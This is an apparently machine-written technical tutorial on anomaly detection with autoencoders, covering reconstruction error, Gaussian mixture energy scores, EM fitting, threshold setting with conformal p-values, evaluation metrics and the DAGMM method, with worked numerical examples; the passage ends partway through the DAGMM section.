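# Gaussian mixture energy scores and reconstruction error for detecting anomalous inputs

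## Anomalies, autoencoders and reconstruction error

Anomaly detection identifies inputs that do not belong with the rest of the data, such as a fraudulent card payment, a cracked part on a production line, or an intrusion in a computer network. Examples of anomalies are usually scarce and rarely cover every kind that can occur, so most methods model only ordinary data and flag whatever departs from it. For complex inputs such as images or network records, the model is often an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it.

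An autoencoder can score how anomalous a new input is in two ways. The older one is reconstruction error, the distance between the input and its rebuilt version. The other fits a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities) to the autoencoder's codes for ordinary data. Each new input then gets an energy, the negative logarithm of its code's density under the mixture, and a higher energy means the input is more anomalous.

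### What counts as an anomaly

"Normal" in this field means ordinary; the bell-shaped distribution goes by the name Gaussian. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from a probability density $p^+(x)$ of normal data and define the set of anomalies as the region where that density is at or below some threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

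This is convenient because it turns detection into density estimation, but it also lumps together inputs that an operator would want to treat differently. Suppose a monitor on a company's office network uses a model fitted to one month of that network's traffic. The month's web browsing, email and file transfers are normal data, and the monitor should accept more of the same. A flood of connections meant to exhaust a server is an anomaly because a different process produced it, and the monitor should flag it. If someone moves the monitor to a hospital, the legitimate traffic there is out-of-distribution input, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. If a backup system in the original office uses an old protocol twice a month, its traffic is a rare normal input, which is a legitimate input from a group with few training examples.

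Ruff and colleagues make a similar distinction with cats. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly and a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier. They then drop the distinction and call all low-density points anomalies, because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. They are right about the methods, but that sameness causes much of the difficulty. Low density is a proxy, and sometimes a poor one, for an input having come from a different process. A density score alone cannot separate the backup protocol from the attack if both lie where training examples are few. It also misses an attack that imitates web browsing closely enough to lie in a dense region.

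Attack traffic is also out-of-distribution if the training month contained none. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish semantic shift, where inputs of a new class appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. The attack is a semantic shift. The hospital traffic is mostly a covariate shift, because people still browse and send email, but in different volumes and at different hours. Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the application. Designers usually want an image classifier to cope with a change of style, while a medical system may do better to reject anything unlike its training data.

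### How an autoencoder works

An autoencoder operates on vectors of numbers, so each input must first be converted into one. Niimi (2026), in *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, did this for NSL-KDD, a public collection of network connection records with 41 attributes each. Niimi gave each category of an attribute such as the protocol or the service its own binary digit, and divided each numerical attribute into about five ranges. Each connection became a vector of 144 zeros and ones.

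The encoder, a neural network $\phi_e$, maps the input $x$, a vector of $D$ numbers, to a latent code $z = \phi_e(x)$ of $d$ numbers, with $d$ usually much smaller than $D$. A second network, the decoder $\phi_d$, maps the code back to a vector of the original length, the reconstruction $\hat{x} = \phi_d(z)$. Training adjusts the weights $\omega$ of both networks together so as to minimise the average squared distance between the $n$ training inputs and their reconstructions:

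$$\min_{\omega} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| x_i - \phi_d(\phi_e(x_i)) \right\|^2 + \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is any extra penalty the designer adds, such as one that favours codes with many zeros. The training program takes a small batch of inputs, computes their reconstructions and the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Niimi's autoencoder had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and was trained for 30 passes through the data.

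The narrow code prevents the network from copying the input to the output, which would otherwise be the best solution and would teach it nothing about the data. To rebuild 144 digits from a few dozen numbers, the network has to use regularities in the training data, such as a service that nearly always goes with one protocol. If both networks are linear, the autoencoder finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the data vary most.

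### Reconstruction error as a score

Once training is over, the anomaly score of a new input is its own squared reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \left\| x - \phi_d(\phi_e(x)) \right\|^2$$

Many implementations divide the squared reconstruction error by the number of coordinates to get a mean squared error, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Autoencoders were used for anomaly detection well before deep networks were practical. In *Visual Anomaly Detection for Images*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021) credit Japkowicz and co-workers with introducing this use.

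A toy example adapted from *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) illustrates the score. In it, every normal input is a point with two equal coordinates between 0 and 5, such as (1, 1) or (4, 4). The encoder can therefore reduce each point to one number, the average of its coordinates, and the decoder outputs that number twice. The point (3, 3) is reconstructed exactly, so its error is 0. The point (3, 1) is encoded as 2 and reconstructed as (2, 2), so its squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Its score is higher because the code relies on the two coordinates being equal, and here they differ.

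Using reconstruction error as an anomaly score assumes that a model trained on normal data reconstructs anomalies worse than normal data. The training loss does not enforce this, because it only contains terms for the training inputs. The network's behaviour on other inputs is a by-product of the narrow code and the penalty. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) similarly argues that because autoencoders do not optimise for detection directly, their success depends on how well the latent space captures the structure of the data. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) call the assumption "not generally reliable" and describe two opposite failures. A model with too much freedom can reconstruct anomalies accurately, while a model with too little capacity can lose legitimate variation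 in the normal data and give ordinary inputs high scores.

A common way to turn scores into decisions is to flag a fixed share of the inputs. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) flags the 5% with the largest errors. Such a rule flags the same share on a quiet day as on a day of attacks, so an operator who can estimate the real rate of anomalies has good reason to use that estimate.

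### The density alternative

In the toy case, the point (100, 100) also has reconstruction error 0, although it is far from every normal input. However, its code is 100, while the codes of normal data run from 0 to 5. A second test can therefore detect it by measuring how densely normal data occupy the region of latent space around its code. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the codes gives this density, and the negative log of the density is the energy. This test would miss the off-diagonal point (3, 1), because its code, 2, is within the normal range. The Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model (DAGMM), a method from 2018, therefore uses both the latent code and reconstruction error. One network produces the code and measures of reconstruction error, and another models the combined features with a Gaussian mixture and computes the energy from it.

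### Clean and mixed training data

So far the training data have contained normal inputs only. Researchers can arrange that in a benchmark, where labels exist and they can remove the anomalies before training. Outside the laboratory it is harder. Nobody has checked every connection in the office network's training month, and an intruder may have been active during it. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of such unlabelled data as a mixture,

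$$\mathbb{P} = (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{P}^+ + \eta\,\mathbb{P}^-$$

where $\mathbb{P}^+$ is the distribution of normal data, $\mathbb{P}^-$ that of anomalies, and $\eta$ the contamination rate. They regard fully and confidently clean data as rare in practice; what passes for clean is often data that someone presumes to be mostly normal.

Training on a mix of normal and anomalous data requires a further assumption. *Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) assumes that anomalies make up so small a fraction of the data that the autoencoder will not learn to reconstruct them accurately. The paper notes that this seems to work when the normal data come from a single class and the anomalies from many others, but fails when the normal data span several classes and the anomalies all come from one. A likely reason is that anomalies that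 resemble one another form a pattern, which a network can learn from fewer examples than it would need to learn unrelated anomalies.

Papers use "semi-supervised" and "unsupervised" in different ways. Bouman and Heskes, like many others, call training on normal data alone "semi-supervised" and training on a mixed set "unsupervised". Ruff and colleagues find that use of "semi-supervised" confusing and reserve the word for cases where some inputs have labels. Other papers call models trained only on normal data "unsupervised". For any published result, it is safest to check what the training set contained.

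### Measuring a detector

Suppose that the office monitor scores 1,000 test connections, of which 100 are attacks, and flags everything above a chosen threshold. The numbers are invented:

| | Attack | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, 80/125 = 0.64. Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, 80/100 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.71 here. All three change if the threshold moves.

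If we test the same detector at the same threshold on 9,900 normal connections instead of 900, the false positive rate, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, is still 5%, but that now means 495 false alarms. Recall stays at 0.80, while precision falls to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24.

Two further measures do away with the threshold by sweeping it over all values. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn anomaly scores higher than a randomly drawn normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, closely related to "average precision") plots precision against recall. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two in matching form. Write $\pi$ for the share of anomalies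 in the test set, FPR for the false positive rate, and let $t$ range over the scores of the anomalies:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s > t)}\right]$$

The denominator $P(s>t)$ is the fraction of all test inputs that score above $t$. If scores are random, this fraction equals the false positive rate, the ratio is 1, and AUPRC is $\pi$. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore three times chance level when a tenth of the test inputs are anomalies, but worse than chance when half are.

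| Measure | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the share of anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | yes | yes |
| Recall | yes | no, at a fixed threshold |
| F1 | yes | yes |
| AUROC | no | no |
| AUPRC | no | yes |

The test procedure can greatly change published F1 scores. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, applied one standard detector to KDD Cup, an older set of network records, and varied only the test procedure. F1 was 0.102 when a fifth of the data was held out for testing and the threshold was set on the training data. Moving the training data's anomalies into the test set and setting the threshold there raised F1 to 0.762. Holding out only 5% of the data, which left few normal inputs in the test set alongside all the anomalies, gave 0.940, and choosing the threshold that maximised F1 gave 0.971. AUROC stayed between 0.735 and 0.737 across all these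 tests.

Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022) reviewed twelve methods in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* and found that papers also differ over which class counts as positive. In the invented example above, treating normal traffic as the positive class raises F1 from 0.71 to 0.96. Papers that name the same data set may also use different versions of it. Alvarez and colleagues used a version of NSL-KDD that is 48% attacks, while Niimi kept a single family of attacks and thinned it to 10%.

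Researchers disagree on the remedy. Fourure and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC instead of F1 and average precision. Alvarez and colleagues prefer F1 and AUPRC, computed on test sets that always contain every available anomaly, because they think AUROC makes detectors look too good when anomalies are few. McDermott and colleagues reject the common belief that AUPRC is generally the better measure for rare positives. By their analysis, AUROC counts all false positives equally, while AUPRC penalises those near the top of the ranking most heavily. This difference seems the most useful basis for choosing a measure. An analyst who can follow up only the twenty highest alarms of the day should care about AUPRC. A reader comparing papers with different test sets can rely on little except AUROC, and then only if the anomalies are of the same kind.

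AUROC and AUPRC can disagree on the same data. Niimi trained a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, and a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic kind of autoencoder, on normal traffic. Their AUROC values were almost the same, at 0.983 and 0.984, but their AUPRC values were 0.960 and 0.881. The variational autoencoder ranks attacks above normal connections about as often as the support vector machine does, but more of its highest scores go to normal connections.

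## How a Gaussian mixture turns latent codes into an energy score

The simplest way to build a density test is two-stage fitting. The designer first trains an autoencoder on normal data, as for reconstruction error, and freezes its weights. The encoder then turns normal inputs into latent codes, and a standard algorithm fits a Gaussian mixture to those codes. DAGMM instead uses an extra network to estimate the memberships and trains everything together. This section uses the latent-only energy as the score, so the decoder is not needed after training.

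In *Few-Shot Adaptation for Anomalous Sound Detection at Low False-Positive Rate*, Lugani, Pichler and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for a blast-furnace stock house, a hall where 13 vibrating screens prepare raw materials. A microphone records the hall, and each 1.37-second clip becomes a 64 × 128 grid of sound intensities. Their variational autoencoder describes a clip by a mean and a log-variance in each of 16 latent dimensions, and the mixture receives all 32 numbers. They trained the autoencoder on 60,000 seconds of normal sound and fitted the mixture to another 60,000 seconds. Using fresh recordings for the mixture is sensible because an encoder may place its training inputs more neatly than new ones, and the mixture should describe the codes that occur in use.

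### The mixture density

A Gaussian mixture with $K$ components gives a code $z$ of $d$ numbers the density

$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k \, N(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

$$N(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|2\pi\Sigma_k|}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k)\right)$$

The weight $\phi_k$ is the share of the data that component $k$ accounts for, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The mean $\mu_k$ is the centre of the component. The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The determinant $|2\pi\Sigma_k|$ grows with the volume over which the component spreads, and dividing by its square root makes the component's density integrate to 1. A broad component therefore has a lower peak than a narrow one.

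### Expectation-maximisation

Fitting would be easy if each code came with a label for its component. Each component's weight would be the fraction of codes with its label, and its mean and covariance would be those of the same codes. If the weights, means and covariances were known instead, Bayes' theorem would give the probability that each code belongs to each component. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations, as set out in *Mixture Models and EM*, a chapter of Christopher Bishop's machine-learning textbook.

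The expectation step holds the parameters fixed and computes the membership of each code $z_i$ in each component $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\phi_k \, N(z_i; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \, N(z_i; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

The maximisation step holds the memberships fixed and recomputes the parameters from all $n$ codes, with each code counting in proportion to its membership. With $n_k = \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$ as the effective number of codes in component $k$,

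$$\phi_k = \frac{n_k}{n}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

No round of the two steps can lower the likelihood of the data, and the routine stops when the improvement becomes negligible.

Take four one-dimensional codes, −3.2, −2.8, 2.9 and 3.1, and start with two components of weight 0.5, means −1 and 1, and variance 1. The first expectation step already gives every code a membership above 0.996 in the component on its own side. The maximisation step then moves the means to −2.99 and 2.98 and shrinks the variances to 0.13 and 0.10. With such narrow components, the next memberships are certain to more than fifty decimal places, and the next maximisation step gives the final answer:

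| Component | Codes | Weight | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.2, −2.8 | 0.5 | −3 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.9, 3.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With real data, the likelihood usually has several local maxima, and the starting point determines which one EM reaches. The starting point often comes from k-means, a quicker routine that assigns each code to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its codes. By default, the Python library scikit-learn runs k-means and then EM once, according to its reference page *sklearn.mixture.GaussianMixture*. Lugani and colleagues used ten random starts.

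### Sample energy

With the mixture density written out, the energy of a new input's code $z$ is

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k \, N(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The logarithm is natural. The mixture's parameters are fixed after fitting, so scoring an input takes one pass through the encoder and one evaluation of this formula. Li, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection in Attributed Networks*, apply the same formula to codes for the nodes of a network and report the nodes with the highest energy. Image researchers also use "energy" for a different score, computed from a classifier's raw outputs.

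Four points show how the energy behaves in the example. The middle column gives the Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is the distance to a component's mean divided by that component's standard deviation.

| Code | Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 3.11 | 1.1 | −0.09 |
| −2.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 15 | 112.5 |

At $z = 3$, the second component contributes $0.5 \times 3.99 = 1.99$ to the density and the first contributes almost nothing. The energy is therefore $-\log 1.99 = -0.69$. At $z = 0$, halfway between the two groups, the nearest component is 15 standard deviations away and the energy is $15^2/2 = 112.5$.

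The energy is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. A density can exceed 1 because it is probability per unit of length (or volume), and only its total over the whole space has to equal 1. The density near $z = 3$ is about 2, but the interval from 2.95 to 3.05 is 0.1 wide and contains a probability of 0.19. Zero is therefore not a natural boundary between normal and anomalous. If the encoder produced the same codes multiplied by 10, every density would be a tenth as large and every energy would rise by 2.3, but the ranking would not change. In $d$ dimensions the rise would be $2.3d$, so energies from two encoders are not comparable. Strongly negative values are common in practice. When Lugani and colleagues later fine-tuned their encoder, they set a target of energies below −20 for normal clips.

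### Why energy and distance can disagree

In the table, 3.11 lies further from its component than −2.8 does, measured in standard deviations, yet it has the lower energy. The reason becomes visible when one component $k$ dominates the sum. Write $d_k(z)$ for the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)}$. Then

$$E(z) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} d_k(z)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|2\pi\Sigma_k| - \log \phi_k$$

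The distance term is 0.605 for 3.11 and 0.5 for −2.8, which favours −2.8 by about 0.1. The log-determinant term favours 3.11 by 0.69, because the second component has half the standard deviation of the first and $\log 2 = 0.69$. The weights are equal, so they cancel.

A single energy threshold therefore treats the components unequally. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector would flag everything more than 1.0 standard deviations from the broad component's mean but nothing within 1.5 standard deviations of the narrow component's mean. If new normal codes followed the fitted mixture exactly, it would flag 32% of those from the broad component and 12% of those from the narrow one. A threshold on Mahalanobis distance would flag the same share of codes from each component.

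The weight term penalises codes from low-weight components. A component with weight 0.01 adds 4.6 to the energy of its codes, compared with 0.7 for a component with weight 0.5. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, object to this penalty in industrial plants, where start-up and shutdown are legitimate but brief. Their detector also computes a second score, $-\max_k \log N(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$, which uses only the best-fitting component and ignores its weight. They standardise both scores and add them. The second score keeps the log-determinant, so a code from a broad component still scores as more anomalous than a code the same number of standard deviations from the mean of a narrow one.

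### Full or diagonal covariance

A full covariance matrix lets a component stretch in any direction. A diagonal one keeps only the variances, so the component can stretch only along the coordinate axes. Suppose a component has its mean at the origin, variance 1 in each of two coordinates, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same energy under a diagonal covariance. Under the full covariance, their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20, so the second code's energy is about 9.5 higher. A single diagonal component can therefore miss an anomaly that breaks the usual relation between two latent coordinates. Several small diagonal components placed along the direction of correlation can approximate the tilted shape.

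The full matrix costs many more parameters. It has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries per component, against $d$ for a diagonal one, and each component also has $d$ numbers for its mean. There are $K-1$ free weights, since they sum to 1. scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models* lists two further options: a tied covariance, where all components share one full matrix, and a spherical one, with a single variance per component. For the 50 components and 32 features of the stock-house detector, the counts come to:

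| Covariance | Parameters in the covariances | Parameters in total |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 26,400 | 28,049 |
| Diagonal | 1,600 | 3,249 |
| Tied | 528 | 2,177 |
| Spherical | 50 | 1,699 |

Lugani and colleagues used full covariance matrices. They had about one clip per second, or 60,000 in all, so an average component has some 1,200 clips for estimating the 560 parameters in its mean and covariance. Smaller components have fewer. Apartsin and Aperstein used diagonal matrices, with 80 components in latent spaces of 10 to 16 dimensions.

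### How many components

With too few components, the mixture assigns high density to regions that contain no data. A single Gaussian fitted to the four codes has mean 0 and variance 9.0. Its energy is 2.0 at $z = 0$ and 2.5 at $z = 3$, so the empty middle scores as more normal than the codes. With too many components, some fit chance patterns in the training sample, and new normal inputs that fall between them get high energies.

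The training likelihood cannot settle the number, because it keeps rising as components are added, as Bishop (2006) notes in a set of lecture slides. One remedy is to compare mixtures by their average energy on held-out normal data. Another is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log L + m \log n$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the training codes, $m$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of codes. The designer picks the mixture with the lowest BIC. In the stock-house case, one more full-covariance component would add 561 parameters, so it would lower the BIC only if it reduced the average training energy by more than about 0.05.

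According to the scikit-learn documentation, BIC recovers the true number of components only when data are abundant and come from a Gaussian mixture. There is no particular reason to expect latent codes to come from one. The documentation also describes a variational Bayesian mixture, which starts with an upper limit on the number of components and can push the weights of unneeded ones close to zero. It is somewhat slower, and the result depends on a prior setting for how concentrated the weights should be.

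The number of components that describes groups well may be too small for estimating density. Apartsin and Aperstein found BIC-optimal counts of 22, 24 and 25 on normal data from three industrial test plants, but computed the energy with 80 components by default. They used more because the codes of a single operating state do not form a bell shape, so one Gaussian per state is too coarse. These criteria assess how well the mixture describes normal data, not how well it detects anomalies, but a designer without labelled anomalies has few other ways to choose the number.

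### Components that shrink onto one point

Maximum likelihood is flawed for every mixture with two or more components because the likelihood has no upper bound. In the four-code example, suppose the first component spreads over all the codes and the second is centred exactly on 3.1 with standard deviation $s$. The second component then adds about $0.2/s$ to the density at 3.1, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. The first component keeps the density at the other three codes above zero, so the likelihood of the whole data set goes to infinity. This cannot happen with a single Gaussian, because shrinking it onto one code would drive the density at all the others to zero.

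Such a mixture is useless as a detector because it gives nearly identical codes very different energies. With $s = 0.001$, the energy is −5.3 at 3.1 but 3.2 at 3.09, which is ten standard deviations from the spike, so only the broad component matters there. In higher dimensions, a component's covariance can be singular, and so have no inverse, even when the component has not shrunk to a point. A full covariance in 32 dimensions is singular unless the component covers at least 33 codes, and a latent coordinate that never varies makes every component's covariance singular.

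The usual way to keep a component from collapsing is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry of every covariance matrix, so that no variance can fall below that constant. The default in scikit-learn is $10^{-6}$, and Lugani and colleagues used $10^{-5}$. The constant has the units of a squared code, so a value that is harmless for codes spread over several units can be larger than the variance of codes spread over thousandths of a unit. Alternatively, one can restart a collapsing component at a random place with a large covariance, or put a prior on the parameters. DAGMM penalizes small variances for the same purpose.

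Lugani and colleagues trained mixtures with and without the added constant, ten times each. With the constant, the average AUPRC rose from 0.20 to 0.23, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.080 to 0.062. The gain in AUPRC is small compared with that variation. The share of fault clips detected at a 1% false-alarm rate also rose, from 58% to 64%. The constant probably helped, but ten runs per version are too few to tell by how much.

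### Computing the energy safely

A program that evaluates the energy formula as written will fail on the most distant inputs, which matter most. At $z = 0$ in the example, the density is about $10^{-49}$. Neural networks commonly run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$, so the program would round the density to zero and return an infinite energy. All sufficiently distant inputs would receive this same score.

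The log-sum-exp method avoids this by working with logarithms throughout. The program computes $a_k = \log\phi_k + \log N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$ for each component directly from the exponent and the log-determinant, takes the largest value $a_{\max}$, and evaluates

$$E(z) = -a_{\max} - \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(a_k - a_{\max})$$

At $z = 0$ the two values are −112.5 and −449.3. Subtracting the larger value from both gives exponents of 0 and −336.8. Their exponentials sum to 1 within rounding, so the energy is 112.5. The determinant can also underflow, because the product of 32 variances of 0.01 is $10^{-64}$. Adding the logarithms of the variances avoids this.

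### Setting the threshold in a deployed detector

The energy scale has no built-in threshold for flagging anomalies, so the operator of a deployed detector has to choose one. The operator usually sets it at a high quantile of the energies of normal inputs that were not used to train the encoder or fit the mixture. If 1% of these held-out energies lie above the threshold, the detector should flag roughly 1% of future normal inputs.

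Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, make this exact. Their scores run the other way, with low values for outliers. Turned round for energies, their p-value for a new code $z$, given held-out normal codes $z_1, \dots, z_n$, is

$$u(z) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : E(z_i) \ge E(z)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags the input if $u(z) \le \alpha$. If the new input is normal and comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its energy is equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ energies, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds even if the mixture fits poorly, but the detector then misses more anomalies.

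With 999 held-out inputs and $\alpha = 0.01$, the rule flags any input whose energy exceeds the tenth-highest held-out energy. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a rate of 1% needs at least 99 held-out inputs and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999.

The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets, but an operator has only one, so the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the average. According to *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on control systems, if the threshold is the $K$-th lowest of $N$ held-out scores, the share of future normal inputs that the detector accepts follows a Beta distribution with parameters $K$ and $N+1-K$ (here $K$ is a rank, not a number of components). With the threshold at the tenth-highest of 999 held-out energies, the actual false-alarm rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for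 90% of held-out sets. With the hundredth-highest of 9,999, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 95%, but detect fewer anomalies.

A threshold set from training-data energies comes out too low, because the mixture fits the training codes more closely than new ones. Apartsin and Aperstein measured this kind of gap for a different score, based on reconstruction residuals, that their detector can optionally include. They fitted the score on the first 80% of the normal record and compared its 95th percentile there with its 95th percentile on the last 20%. The later value was 5.24 times the earlier one on one plant, 1.17 times on another and 0.85 times on the third. Because the split is chronological, the largest ratio may reflect a change in the plant as well as overfitting. Such a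 change also voids the guarantee of Bates and colleagues, even with held-out data.

Undetected anomalies among the held-out inputs usually raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they often make the false-alarm rate lower than intended, because their scores tend to be high. If 50 of the 999 held-out inputs were anomalies with the highest energies, a threshold set at the tenth-highest energy would be an anomaly's energy. The detector would then raise almost no false alarms but would also miss most anomalies of the same kind.

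The stock-house detector scores one clip per second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 864 false alarms a day and a rate of 0.1% means 86. Lugani and colleagues' regularised mixture caught 64% of clips from faults staged by plant staff at the 1% rate, and 9% at the 0.1% rate. Fine-tuning the encoder on recordings from one faulty machine, with the mixture unchanged, raised detection on other machines to 89% and 61% respectively, but this requires a first fault to learn from.

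Operators may care more about the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus the precision. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to their p-values, keeps the expected share below a chosen level $q$. For a batch of $m$ inputs, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $qi/m$, and flags the inputs with the $i$ smallest p-values. This requires a large held-out set. For example, to flag 10 inputs out of 10,000 at $q = 0.1$, their p-values must be at most 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 held-out inputs. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the realised share that hold at all thresholds at once, so an operator can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

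Some software takes its quantile from mixed data instead. Seldon's *Auto-Encoding Gaussian Mixture Model*, the manual page for an implementation of DAGMM, says that a good threshold is often hard to find. It suggests using a batch of normal and anomalous inputs in which the percentage of normal inputs is roughly known, and setting the threshold at that percentile, which is 95 in its example. Benchmark studies often set the threshold the same way, using the known share of anomalies. The false-alarm rate on normal inputs then depends on how many anomalies are among the flagged inputs.

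## How the encoder and the mixture are trained together

Two-stage fitting trains the encoder first and then fits the mixture to its codes. The codes keep whatever helps the decoder rebuild the input, and the mixture has to fit them however they are distributed. *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Zong, Song et al., ICLR 2018) proposed training both parts on one objective instead. The method, DAGMM, combines an autoencoder, called the compression network, with an estimation network that predicts the memberships EM would otherwise compute.

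### One training step

Zong and colleagues built a small network for the KDD Cup connection records. Each connection is a vector of 120 numbers. The encoder passes it through layers of 60, 30 and 10 units and outputs a single number, the latent code $z_c$. The decoder has the same layers in reverse and outputs the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each training step runs a batch of 1,024 connections through the encoder and decoder.

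The program then computes two measures of reconstruction error for each connection, the relative Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity:

$$z_r = \left( \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|}{\|x\|}, \; \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\|x\| \, \|\hat{x}\|} \right)$$

The relative distance gives the size of the error as a fraction of the input's length. The cosine similarity is 1 if the reconstruction points in the same direction as the input, and lower otherwise. If the decoder returned the input multiplied by 0.5, the relative distance would be 0.5 but the cosine similarity would still be 1. In the earlier toy example, the anomaly (3, 1) and the normal point (2, 2) both have the code 2 and the reconstruction (2, 2), but their error features differ. The anomaly has a relative distance of 0.45 and a cosine similarity of 0.89, while the normal point has 0 and 1.

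The code $z_c$ and the two error features $z_r$ form the vector $z = [z_c, z_r]$, which has three numbers in the KDD Cup network. The estimation network passes this vector through one hidden layer of 10 units and outputs four numbers, one per mixture component. A softmax makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1, so they can serve as memberships $\hat\gamma_{ik}$. The estimation network has 84 weights, compared with about 19,000 in the autoencoder.

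Next, the program computes the mixture's parameters from the batch using the formulas from EM's maximisation step, with the predicted memberships in place of those from Bayes' theorem. Training does not alternate between two steps as EM does. The program recomputes the parameters for every batch, so the optimiser does not store or adjust them directly.

The program then uses the energy formula to compute each connection's joint energy, and combines the energies with the reconstruction errors into one loss. Because the means and covariances are differentiable functions of the batch, the gradient of the loss passes through them, and through the inverses of the covariance matrices, back to all three networks. The optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly before the next batch.

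Scoring new inputs requires a fixed mixture, so the program computes the mixture's parameters one last time from a large set of training inputs. The energy formula doesn't use the memberships that the estimation network outputs, so a deployed detector can drop that network. The detector still needs the decoder to compute the error features.

### The objective

For a batch of $N$ inputs, the loss is

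$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(z_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\Sigma_{kjj}}$$

with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.005$. The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss. The second is the mean energy, and minimising it maximises the likelihood of the batch under the mixture, which is also what EM does. The difference is that EM can only adjust the mixture to the codes, while here training can also move the codes to suit the mixture. The third term adds up the inverses of all the variances on the diagonals of the covariance matrices. In the KDD Cup network there are 12 of them, for three features in each of four components. If all 12 variances are 1, the term contributes 0.06 to the loss, and if they are all 0.01, it contributes 6.

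### Why error features and joint training

Zong and colleagues added the error features because the code alone missed some attacks. In their network data, certain spoofing attacks had codes similar to those of normal traffic, but their reconstruction error distinguished them. A one-dimensional code makes such overlaps likely because it places every kind of connection along a single line.

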